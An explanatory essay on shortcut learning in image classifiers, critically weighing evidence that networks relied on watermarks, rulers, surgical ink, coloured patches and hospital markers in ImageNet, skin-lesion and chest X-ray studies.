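The researchers applied this to VGG-16, a widely used neural network trained on ImageNet. To check the ranking, they looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and noted which seemed to contain a shortcut. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a suspected shortcut. In the other two sets, the score predicted suspected shortcuts about as well as chance, and even a score in the lowest 2% did not guarantee that a class was clean. Because the researchers judged only what looked suspicious, the check shows that the score can be used to find odd groups of pictures, but not that the model relies on whatever makes them odd.

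Some of the groups are easy to recognise as accidents of the data. Pictures of garbage trucks had a watermark in the bottom left corner, and some mountain bikes had a grey border and a watermark. Pictures of cartons had Chinese characters across the middle or a website's watermark at the bottom right, which also appears in many other classes. For "stole", a scarf or shawl, the heatmaps in one group highlighted the heads of shop mannequins. The paper doesn't give the number of pictures with each cue, but it describes only a few as having rounded corners, another suspected cue for "stole".

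Other candidates are less clearly shortcuts. The "laptop" class had the most striking score because it contained a large group of almost identical pictures of the same computer-drawn laptop, seen from the same angle with different designs on the lid. A lid is part of a laptop, so heat on it is not necessarily a fault. The "jigsaw puzzle" group had the same pattern of puzzle-piece outlines laid over different images. The exact layout is accidental, but the outlines make an image look like a jigsaw puzzle, and Anders and colleagues say nothing else identifies the class in many of these pictures.

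The researchers also clustered relevance scores from layers inside the network, which apply to learned patterns instead of pixels. This should make it easier to group images that share a cue, even when the cue's position varies. For "swimming trunks", the groups separated most clearly at an inner layer. The two groups that contributed most to this separation showed ordinary swimming trunks, and the third showed men's bare upper bodies, which the researchers regarded as a shortcut. The most distinct group may therefore be harmless, and someone who checked only the top two groups would have missed the suspected shortcut.

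### Pasting the cues into other pictures

Anders and colleagues tested several candidate cues by pasting each one into every picture of a validation set with 100 ImageNet classes. They compared two versions of the network, each trained for ten more rounds. They trained the first on the usual pictures and the second on pictures with the cue pasted into some examples of every class, so that the cue no longer indicated any one class. If the first version does badly on pictures with the cue added and the second does much better, the cue probably affected the first version's answers.

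| Class and cue | Result on pictures with the cue pasted in |
|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle: outlines of pieces | Usual version collapsed; second version reached about 50% accuracy |
| Carton: Chinese characters | Second version clearly better |
| Stole: mannequin head | Second version slightly better |
| Carton: website watermark | Weak effect on both, no visible difference |
| Stole: rounded corners | Little effect on either |
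| Garbage truck: watermark | Little effect on either |

The garbage truck result surprised the researchers. Its heatmaps formed a well-separated group with strong heat on the watermark, yet pasting the watermark into other pictures hardly changed the accuracy. The network may still have relied on the watermark a little, since it could raise the "garbage truck" score without making it the highest, which would leave the accuracy unchanged. But someone who looked only at the heatmaps would have expected a much larger effect.

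The jigsaw result also needs caution, because the outlines cover much of the picture and could make a dog harder to recognise even for a model that had never learned to connect them with jigsaw puzzles. The second version was trained on pictures with outlines, which could have taught it to recognise objects despite them. Knowing how often the usual version labelled pictures with outlines "jigsaw puzzle" would help separate the two explanations, because an ordinary obstruction would lead to a wider mixture of wrong answers.

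These results concern one network design from 2014. A newer model may have been trained on pictures without these watermarks, or may have learned to use different ones, so it would need its own test.

### Suppressing a cue inside the network

It is hard to cut a mannequin head out of a photograph without leaving a hole. Anders and colleagues therefore also tried to add and remove cues inside the network. They took the numbers that one layer produces for a picture and trained a simple linear classifier to tell pictures with the cue from pictures without it. The classifier's weights form a direction v, scaled to length 1, which should correspond to the cue. To suppress the cue, they replaced the part of each picture's numbers x that lies along this direction with the average for clean pictures, z:

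h(x) = x − v(vᵀx) + v(vᵀz)

If x is (5, 2), v is (1, 0) and z is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). Only the first number changes.

The researchers first added the mannequin-head direction to test pictures at an inner layer. With each picture's scores scaled so that the highest was 1, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the average for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. After they suppressed the direction, the averages were 0.87 for the correct class and 0.11 for "stole".

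The recovery proves little, as they acknowledge, because the correction removes the same direction that the test had just added. The rise for "stole" is more informative, but only if the direction represents mannequin heads. Heatmaps for the direction at this layer also highlighted the stoles. If the direction partly represents stoles, adding it would raise the "stole" score even if that score did not depend on the heads.

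The same problem is more serious for Adience, a collection of face photographs. Anders and colleagues trained a network to label the faces as male or female, and it reached 94.02% accuracy on held-out pictures. Shirt collars are common in the pictures of men and rare in those of women. The researchers selected pictures of men with and without collars by hand to find a direction for the collar. They did not report a SpRAy search on this dataset.

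Adding this direction at a late layer raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. But the heatmaps suggest that the direction also stood for uncovered ears, and in pictures of women it sometimes picked up long hair or a pearl necklace. So the rise shows that the network used something in this mixture, but not how much the collar contributed.

Suppressing the direction in unaltered photographs had a much smaller effect. Among men, 8.4% of the wrong answers became right and 0.4% of the right answers became wrong. Among women, the figures were 3.1% and 0.9%. If 94% of 1,000 men and 94% of 1,000 women were labelled correctly at first, about 7 people would gain a correct label and 12 would lose one, a change to roughly 1% of all the answers. The actual overall accuracy also fell slightly. This may mean that the network's answers seldom depended on the collar, or that the direction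 did not represent the collar well enough to remove its effect.

### Which shortcuts does SpRAy miss?

Anders and colleagues got some idea of what SpRAy misses by planting colour cues in images of handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, each on a version of the data where about 20% of the examples of one digit were coloured and all other examples were white. They then coloured every test image to see how many each network would mistake for that digit.

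For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell below 30%, and the heatmaps of coloured and white digits formed clearly different groups. The heatmaps separated well for coloured 1s too, although the colour caused relatively little confusion. The network trained with coloured 8s also tended to call other coloured digits 8, but SpRAy missed this cue, even though a single bright colour is an easy case. The researchers had also kept the relevance for red, green and blue separate. Most heatmaps add the three together, which would have discarded the most useful information.

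Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions, using small datasets where a shortcut cue almost always appeared with the same class, as might happen with medical images from a few hospitals. They were comparing five ways of correcting a model that relies on a shortcut. Four of these require labels showing which training pictures contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender ran each of the four twice, first with the correct labels and then with labels from SpRAy.

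Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy works poorly when features are complex or when very few pictures break the usual pattern. These rare pictures, such as a horse without a tag or a car with one, are the most important for correcting a model. The validation data also contain too few of them to show reliably which correction has worked. Apart from labelling pictures by hand, though, Delzer and Bender know of no widely suitable alternative to SpRAy. They work in the same Berlin research group as some of SpRAy's developers, so they had no obvious reason to be hard on it. But Bender had helped to propose the correction method that did best in their comparison, and that method does not need these labels.

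The way SpRAy links heatmaps helps explain why it has trouble with cues that only a few pictures share. In a class of 1,000 pictures, it links each heatmap to its seven nearest neighbours. If only three pictures share a cue, each can link to just two others with that cue, and its remaining five links must go to pictures without it. The three therefore can't form a separate group, however similar their heatmaps are.

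A cue that the model uses in every picture of a class is also hard to find, because the heatmaps would form one connected group, like those of a class without any shortcut. The Fisher vector model's aeroplane class came close to this case. The model relied on plain background in the upper part of the picture, especially at the top left, but the eigenvalues gave little sign of it. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the pattern only when they looked closely at the t-SNE map.

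## Do skin-lesion classifiers rely on rulers and ink marks?

Rulers and purple ink marks beside a mole are easy to see, so researchers did not need SpRAy, a method for finding overlooked cues, to discover them. They only had to find out whether classifiers use them. The clearest evidence comes from insertion tests.

A diameter over 6 millimetres is a warning sign of melanoma, so doctors often lay a ruler beside lesions that worry them. They also mark the skin near suspicious lesions with a surgical pen, usually in gentian violet. Because doctors' suspicions are right more often than chance, both cues help predict melanoma, though neither is a feature of the disease. A classifier that uses these cues is partly relying on the doctor's judgment, which is missing when someone photographs their own mole with a phone.

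### Where did the ruler story come from?

In 2017, a Stanford team (Esteva et al.) described in *Nature* a skin-lesion classifier trained on about 129,000 images. The team found that it matched board-certified dermatologists on a separate set of biopsied lesions. The earliest account of the ruler problem seems to be a Daily Beast interview later that year with Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team. According to the article, dermatologists tended to measure only the lesions that worried them, and if a ruler was in the picture, "the algorithm was more likely to call a tumor malignant".

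The article mentions no heatmap and no test in which anyone added or removed a ruler. The academic paper usually cited for the story is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), which Novoa co-wrote. It is a three-page response to two letters about automated diagnosis, a format with little room for an experiment. The story spread anyway, and one post recorded by Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research papers, repeats the cardiologist Eric Topol's description of the ruler as the "classic medical neural net fake out".

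A perfect classifier would produce the same pattern, so the observation doesn't show that the classifier relied on rulers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 lesions with a ruler are malignant, compared with 200 of 1,000 without one. A classifier that ignores rulers and makes no mistakes will call 60% of the first group malignant and 20% of the second.

A better comparison would use only benign lesions and check whether the classifier wrongly flags more of those with a ruler. Conditional dependence tests formalize this idea. But the benign lesions that doctors chose to measure probably look more like cancer than the others, so even this comparison could mislead. Novoa's explanation is plausible, and he knew the data well, but the published accounts don't include the evidence needed to check it.

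### Ink on the skin

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) directly tested how ink affects a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network analyses *dermoscopic* images (magnified pictures of the skin surface taken with special equipment) and scores the probability that each lesion is a melanoma.

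The team tested the network on 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles, or *nevi*. They had images of each lesion with and without gentian violet markings, and they made a third set by cropping out the markings by hand. They measured *sensitivity*, the share of melanomas that the network flagged, and *specificity*, the share of benign moles that it did not flag.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
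|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the melanoma scores, and the number of false alarms more than tripled. The rise in sensitivity comes from a single melanoma.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity because it depends only on how the lesions rank against each other. Suppose two moles score 0.2 and 0.4, two melanomas score 0.6 and 0.7, and the network flags anything above 0.5. If ink adds 0.25 to every score, the moles rise to 0.45 and 0.65 and the melanomas to 0.85 and 0.95. Every melanoma still ranks above every mole, so the AUC is still 1, but the network now flags one of the two moles, so the specificity drops from 1 to 0.5. In practice, some pictures have ink and others don't, so a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked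 melanoma, which would lower the AUC.

This insertion test is much stronger evidence than the three edited pictures in the copyright-tag case, because it used the same lesions and the same trained network and measured the effect over a whole set of images. Cropping is a less precise removal test because it also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion larger in the frame. The network gave 3 false alarms on the cropped images and 17 on the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove ink.

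The experiment doesn't show why ink raised the scores. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma pictures the network had trained on, which would make this a Clever Hans shortcut. That is reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure how often ink appeared there. The network may instead have learned a real sign of melanoma and misapplied it to ink. Several colours within one mole, including blue, can be a warning sign, and gentian violet adds a bluish purple. In that case, the network could have responded this way even if it had never seen surgical ink during training. Retraining it on pictures where ink was equally common in both classes would help to separate the explanations. If the effect disappeared, the training data would be the likely cause.

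The team also made gradient heatmaps, which indicated that the blue markings were associated with the extra false alarms. The comparison of marked and unmarked images had already shown that the scores rose with the markings. Because the heatmaps highlighted the ink, they make it slightly less likely that the rise came from differences in lighting or camera position between the two images of a lesion.

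### Six scale bars on the same lesions

Two years later, members of the same group tested rulers in a similar way in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021). They digitally added scale bars in six designs from different manufacturers to images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. Together with the unaltered images, this made seven sets and 910 images. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier whose network had been trained on more than 150,000 images.

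Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%, wrongly flagging 13 of the 107 benign moles. Four of the six scale bars significantly reduced specificity, to between 43.9% (60 moles wrongly flagged) and 0% (all 107).

Sensitivity stayed between 87% and 95.7% for all the bars, so the network missed one to three of the 23 melanomas in every set. With the worst bar, it called all 107 moles melanomas and still called at least one melanoma benign. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC. One of them reduced it to 0.520, close to chance, which means the network could barely rank melanomas above moles. The ink did not have this effect.

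This is strong evidence that a scale bar can change the classifier's answer, but it is less clear that the network had learned to connect rulers with cancer. If it had learned a general idea of "ruler", all six designs should have raised the scores, but two had no significant effect on specificity. The network may have learned particular designs that appeared with melanomas in its training pictures, or it may have reacted to dense black lines or some other pattern it had rarely seen on skin. Adding other line patterns of similar size and contrast could test this. If those raised the scores just as much, an association between rulers and melanoma would be an unlikely explanation.

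The commercial test shows that the worry about rulers was justified, but we still don't know how much the 2017 Stanford classifier relied on them. The test can't confirm the story about that classifier, which was a different network trained on different pictures. The ruler in the story was also a physical one beside the lesion, while the bars in the test were graphics on a dermoscopic image.

### Diagnosis with the lesion covered up

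Other researchers have asked more broadly how much a network can learn about the diagnosis from everything around the lesion. In a 2019 study, Alceu Bissoto and colleagues covered the lesions with black boxes and trained networks on what was left. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the experiment with the background erased too.

The researchers used 2,594 pictures from the 2018 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a large public archive of dermoscopic images. They sorted the lesions into melanomas and two benign types. To erase the background, they replaced each pixel outside the lesion with the pixel at the same position in the average training picture, so that every picture had the same uninformative surroundings. The table gives the AUC for each condition.

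| Treatment of the lesion | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Left visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Hidden, with its outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Hidden under a black box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Hidden under a box covering at least 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 |

A network reached a surprisingly high AUC of 0.711 without the lesion in its input. Bissoto and colleagues say this surpassed the benchmarks for human specialists, and they interpret it as evidence that networks rely on spurious correlations.

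But the researchers trained a separate network for each condition, and a network trained only on images with the lesion boxed out can learn only from the background. The experiment therefore shows that the background is informative, but not that an ordinary network relies on it when the lesion is visible. Testing that would require training a network on whole pictures and then changing only the background, as Winkler and colleagues did by adding ink.

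The first row of the table suggests that the surroundings add relatively little when the lesion is visible. Erasing them lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.815. Part of that drop may reflect the loss of legitimate information, because the skin around a lesion can help with diagnosis.

The team also took networks trained on ISIC pictures and tested them on the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*, a teaching collection for dermatologists. With at least 70% of the picture covered, the AUC was 0.715, about the same as on ISIC. The networks had therefore learned something that also worked on a different collection, unlike the copyright tag on horse photographs. They can't have relied mainly on the coloured patches in some ISIC pictures, because the atlas has none.

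### Seven artefacts labelled by hand

To find out what the networks might be using, Bissoto and colleagues checked all 2,594 ISIC pictures and 872 from the atlas for dark corners, hair, a border of the gel that doctors put on the skin, gel bubbles, a ruler, ink or a coloured patch. They then measured how strongly each artefact was associated with malignancy.

The associations were modest, which counts against the idea that rulers or ink explain most of the result with the covered lesions. One possible explanation from Bissoto and colleagues is that a network might combine several weak cues into a stronger one. For example, a cue that appears in 30% of malignant pictures and 20% of benign ones gives an AUC of only 0.55, but a network that simply counted seven independent cues like this would reach about 0.66.

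The second explanation, which they find more probable, is that the important cues are hard for people to see. Different cameras or ways of taking the picture could leave traces that a network detects easily. Hand labels for rulers and ink would miss these traces. Counterfactual audits, which generate altered versions of a picture, are one way to look for them.

The researchers also trained networks to detect each artefact. On ordinary ISIC pictures, these networks had an AUC of 0.982 for rulers, 0.978 for ink and 0.982 for patches. With 90% of the pixels covered, the AUCs were still 0.881, 0.814 and 0.979. So a diagnostic network could easily learn to recognise these artefacts, although this doesn't mean that it uses them.

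Heatmaps did little to answer this question. Bissoto and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, failed on their complicated network and that Grad-CAM maps were too coarse. They rejected occlusion because a mild blur might have no effect and a solid patch might confuse the network. Unlike in the well-known successes, the researchers couldn't get usable maps, even though they had a list of suspected cues.

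They instead chose pictures with obvious artefacts and looked for the pictures that the network represented most similarly. The network trained on whole pictures seemed to group them by oval shapes rather than by ink or dark corners as such. These ovals could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the edge of a large lesion. If this is right, asking whether the network relies on "ink" may be too simple, because one learned pattern can respond to a surgical mark in one picture and a real lesion border in another. The evidence is only a handful of selected examples, though.

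The team then built *trap sets*, in which the artefacts were strongly associated with one diagnosis in the training pictures and the association was reversed in the test pictures. The reversal would not affect a network that did not use the artefacts. ResNet-18, a small standard network, had an AUC of 0.447 on the test pictures, slightly worse than chance. The same network reached 0.722 on the dermoscopic atlas, so it had learned something about lesions, but the reversed artefacts cancelled that benefit on the test pictures.

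Erasing the background raised the trap-test AUC to 0.624. Some of the problem probably remained because hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often lie over the lesion itself. The researchers also tried training a network to remove information about the artefacts from its internal representation. This raised the trap-test AUC only to 0.514, but it also improved the atlas result to 0.760. These experiments show that networks use the artefacts when the association is strong. They don't measure how much a network would use rulers or ink in the original collection, because the researchers had amplified the association.

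### Could the explanation be the size of the lesion?

Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that their experiments don't support the claims of strong bias in the ISIC pictures. They point out that a black box covering the lesion still shows roughly how much of the picture the lesion fills. Lesions that fill more of the picture are more likely to be malignant, so a network could use the size of the box without any cues from rulers or cameras.

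One test used no neural network, only the fraction of the picture that the lesion covered as a melanoma score, so a lesion filling 40% of the picture scored 0.4. On a combined collection from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC challenges, this score had an AUC of 0.722. The area of a box around the lesion gave 0.715, and a box enlarged to cover at least 70% of the picture gave 0.622.

This is a good objection, but size doesn't seem to explain everything. With the largest boxes, Bissoto and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.711, well above the other study's 0.622. When they erased the background and left only a box, the network could use only the box's size, shape and position, and its AUC fell to 0.598. The two studies used different selections of ISIC pictures, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the box's geometry accounts for perhaps half of the network's advantage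 over chance, and the background for the rest.

It is also debatable whether a lesion's size in the picture is a legitimate cue. Real diameter matters to dermatologists, but the same mole fills more of the frame if the camera is closer. Bissoto and colleagues note that no common guidelines keep sizes comparable between pictures. Bolelli and colleagues suggest that the association may arise because large, irregular melanomas are hard to fit into the frame. Like the water around boats, the cue may still work on other datasets. On 25,849 private images from the University Hospital of Modena, the fraction of the picture covered by the lesion had an AUC of 0.698.

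In most of their other experiments, Bolelli and colleagues altered the signs that dermatologists look for, such as asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and diameter. They trained and tested a new network on each altered version. The table shows the AUC for EfficientNet-B3, one of their two network designs.

| Change to the picture | ISIC | Modena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| Lesion made more symmetrical | 0.945 | 0.769 |
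| Border hidden under a thick black line | 0.961 | 0.790 |
| Colour removed | 0.956 | 0.767 |
| Only the lesion's shape shown | 0.802 | 0.703 |
| Every lesion scaled to fill 80% of the picture | 0.972 | 0.810 |

Bolelli and colleagues conclude that networks learn genuine signs of melanoma and can use the remaining ones when one is missing. But hiding the border or removing the colour leaves most rulers and pen marks in place, so a network that relied on those would do well too. Bolelli and colleagues accept that the scores alone can't distinguish the two possibilities. They also use Grad-CAM heatmaps, which highlight the lesion and its border, but warn that interpreting such maps can be subjective.

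The last row is better evidence for their position than the heatmaps. The researchers cropped most of the images closely so that each lesion filled 80% of the picture, which would have removed much of the surrounding skin and many of the objects on it. The AUC rose slightly, and for their other network design it fell by only 0.002. So networks can do about as well with most of the surroundings gone. This doesn't show what the network trained on uncropped pictures relied on, because a network may use a ruler in the picture even if it doesn't need one.

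Only 7% of the Modena pictures have a ruler, 1.9% have ink and none have patches. The network's AUC fell from 0.967 on the ISIC pictures to 0.798 on these, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 72% to 50%. It may have done worse because it had fewer rulers and ink marks to rely on, but the hospital also used different equipment and had a different mix of patients. The researchers could have tested the effect of rulers more directly by comparing false alarms on benign lesions with and without a ruler, since about 1,800 of the Modena pictures have one. They don't report such a comparison, and they didn't edit rulers, ink marks or patches in any experiment.

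The studies therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Winkler and colleagues changed the input to an already trained commercial network and showed that ink and some scale bars changed its output. Bissoto and colleagues and Bolelli and colleagues mostly trained new networks on altered ISIC pictures, which measures how much information the pictures still contain. Bolelli and colleagues argue convincingly that lesion size explains part of the result with the black boxes, but this has little bearing on the commercial network. A network can get most of its accuracy from real features of the lesion and still give a false positive when there is ink on the skin beside it.

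### Coloured patches and what the heatmaps contributed

The third well-known cue is coloured patches stuck to the skin beside a lesion. Anders and colleagues found these patches when they examined a network trained on the ISIC 2019 collection. The patches appeared with ordinary moles, so if a network relied on them, a patch beside a melanoma could lower the melanoma score. Ink causes the opposite mistake, a false alarm, which is generally less dangerous than a missed melanoma.

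As with the watermark on garbage trucks, an editing test is still needed to check whether the network relies on the patches that the heatmaps highlight. The most useful test would be to paste patches beside melanomas and count how many the network then misses.

The patches are large and bright, and Bissoto and colleagues labelled them by looking at the pictures. People could therefore suspect a shortcut without heatmaps. The heatmaps supported that suspicion, and SpRAy connected the patches to a particular network.

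In a separate test, ink marks raised the classifier's false alarms from 17 to 58. Doctors already knew about the marks, and the gradient heatmaps illustrated their effect, but the test result would be just as convincing without them.

Evidence other than attribution also established the ruler shortcut, and the first published account did not include even an illustrative heatmap. A dermatologist described a pattern in one classifier's answers, and an insertion test on a different classifier later showed that some scale bars can have a very large effect. Dermatologists worked out the shortcut from their own habits, so it is a mistake to cite it as a success for attribution methods.

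## What did chest X-ray classifiers learn from hospital markers?

People often cite the metal marker on chest X-rays alongside the ruler as an example of a medical shortcut. Before taking an X-ray, a technician places a small metal letter on or beside the patient to mark the left or right side. The style and position of this *laterality marker* vary between hospitals, so a classifier can use it to tell where an X-ray was taken. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, the classifier can improve its score by recognising the hospital.

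*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the usual source for the claim that chest X-ray classifiers learned from hospital markers. It gives strong evidence that a pneumonia classifier relied on differences between hospitals, but much weaker evidence that the classifier relied on the marker, because the heatmaps that highlight the marker come from a different network.

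### Three hospitals and one surprising score

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three sources.

| Source | X-rays | Patients | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 39 (1.0%) |

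The difference in pneumonia rates is partly real, because most of the Mount Sinai X-rays show inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana X-rays show outpatients. But the labels also differ. For Mount Sinai, a program assigned them from the radiologists' reports and counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

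The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both together. They then measured the AUC on X-rays that were not used in training.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

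The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The lower score is not clear evidence of a failure at an unfamiliar hospital, because it is the highest any of the three networks reached in Indiana. With only 39 pneumonia cases there, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The 0.931 is odd because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH X-rays and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays, both well below its score on the two sets combined.

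### The AUC of a predictor that knows only the hospital

Suppose a predictor ignores the X-ray and gives one high score to every picture from Mount Sinai and one low score to every picture from the NIH. Let p be the share of the pneumonia pictures that come from Mount Sinai, and q the share of the pictures without pneumonia that come from the NIH. To find the AUC, draw one picture with pneumonia and one without:

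- The predictor ranks them correctly if the pneumonia picture is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, which has probability pq.
- It gives them the same score if both are from the same hospital, which has probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. A tie counts as half.
- It ranks them wrongly in every other case, which adds nothing.

The AUC is therefore

AUC = pq + ½[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = (p + q)/2

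because the terms in pq cancel. From the counts for the two hospitals, p is 14,515/15,868, or 0.915, and q is 110,767/138,648, or 0.799. The AUC is 0.857.

After external review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues ran this predictor on the test X-rays and reported an AUC of 0.861. The calculation above uses all the X-rays. Their accuracy figures imply that about 36% of the Mount Sinai test X-rays had pneumonia, compared with 34.2% overall, and the formula gives about 0.86 with the 36% rate. A predictor that uses no information about a patient's lungs therefore gets a higher AUC on the combined set than the real networks got at their own hospitals.

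The same reasoning shows where the joint network's 0.931 came from. About 18% of the possible pairs have both pictures from Mount Sinai, where the network's AUC was 0.805. About 7% have both from the NIH, where it was 0.733. The remaining 75% mix the two hospitals. If x is the share of the mixed pairs that the network ranked correctly, then

0.931 ≈ 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.748 × x

and x is about 0.98. The same calculation gives about 0.89 for the network trained only on Mount Sinai and 0.79 for the one trained only on the NIH.

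Neither of those two networks could have learned that pneumonia is more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. They may have ranked many mixed pairs correctly because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and their lungs looked worse. Training on both hospitals raised the figure to 98% but hardly changed how well the network ranked patients within either hospital. This is what one would expect if the network had learned to identify the hospital and give Mount Sinai's X-rays higher scores.

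### Changing only the pneumonia rate

Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation with five datasets, each containing 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and men and women had equal rates. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The researchers trained a new network on each dataset and tested it on held-out X-rays from the same dataset and on the Indiana X-rays. The third column of the table gives the result of the formula above for each split.

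| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC from the hospital alone (calculated) | Network's AUC on the two hospitals | Network's AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on and from unfamiliar ones. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the two training hospitals. The last two rows reverse the natural pattern by making pneumonia more common in the NIH images than in the Mount Sinai images. If the networks had only been responding to the sicker-looking lungs of Mount Sinai's patients, this reversal should have lowered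 the AUC, but it still rose well above 0.739.

The harm in Indiana is less certain. All four networks trained on unequal collections scored lower there than the network trained on the balanced one, but the intervals are wide. The lowest AUC was 0.641 (interval 0.552 to 0.730), compared with 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) for the balanced network. The experiment is convincing evidence that the networks relied on hospital identity, but it gives only a rough idea of how much this would reduce performance at a new hospital.

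It also doesn't show how the networks recognised the hospital, because the marker, the scanner and the way the hospital stored its files all stayed the same throughout.

### The metal token in the heatmaps

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital each X-ray came from. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. They made class activation maps for this network on a 7 by 7 grid. On some NIH images, the brightest cell lay on the metal token.

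The hospital-marker story comes from these heatmaps, and the way the researchers prepared them affects how they look. For each cell, they took the evidence for the NIH, subtracted the evidence for the other two hospitals, and then subtracted the average across all cells in the image. Suppose that after the first subtraction, the cell with the token scores 9 and the other 48 cells score 5 each. The average is about 5.08, so subtracting it leaves 3.92 for the token's cell and −0.08 for every other cell. The token then seems to be the only evidence on the heatmap, although each of the other cells provided more than half as much.

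Zech and colleagues explain that they subtracted the average because so many cells pointed to the right hospital that the token would otherwise have been hard to pick out. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells individually identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no X-ray had fewer than 21 such cells. The corners contributed most, but the researchers conclude that the network did not need the token.

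This conclusion is probably right, though the grid isn't a clean test of it. By the last layer, each cell contains information from a much wider area than the square it covers on the heatmap, so some cells away from the token may also contain information about it. Painting out the token and running the network again would have settled the question.

A similar analysis within Mount Sinai supports the researchers' view that hospitals leave many traces in their X-rays. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. When the researchers later looked through the images by hand, they found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images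 with black and white reversed and with distinctive text on them.

The heatmaps support the claim that a network can use a token to recognise a hospital, although no edit was made to test it. The evidence that a pneumonia network relied on hospital identity is stronger. But the paper does not show that this network used the token to predict pneumonia. In the heatmap caption, Zech and colleagues write only that models "can leverage" such features when they go along with disease. With so many other signs of the hospital available, the pneumonia network might have performed almost as well without any tokens. The obvious way to find out would have been to edit the tokens out of the pneumonia test pictures, but Zech and colleagues don't report doing this.

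### The "PORTABLE" label

Zech's blog post about the work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, includes heatmaps for disease predictions. In one example, a network trained on NIH data correctly predicted cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The heatmap highlighted the heart, but also the edges of the image, the letter L and a printed label reading "PORTABLE".

Technicians use portable machines for patients who are too sick to leave bed, many of whom have advanced heart disease. In a second picture, from an ordinary machine, the heart again counted in favour of cardiomegaly, but the area around the marker counted against it. Zech suggests that the network used the heart and then raised or lowered its estimate depending on the type of machine.

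To make these heatmaps, he computed the disease probability from each of the 49 cells alone and compared it with the disease's rate in the whole collection:

score = ln(probability from the cell / overall rate)

The overall pneumonia rate was 1.2%, so a cell that gave 2.4% would score ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that gave 0.6% would score −0.69.

The pneumonia examples are more worrying than the cardiomegaly one. The network gave one patient a 5% probability of pneumonia, which put the image at the 97.5th percentile of the collection. The suspicious area was in the lower right lung, but the heatmap gave negative scores to two of the most suspicious parts of it and the strongest positive scores to the bottom edge of the image. In another patient, the affected part of the lung had a strongly negative score, while the "PORTABLE" label, the marker and the edges had positive ones. Zech thinks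 the network relied more on such features for pneumonia because its signs are harder to detect than an enlarged heart.

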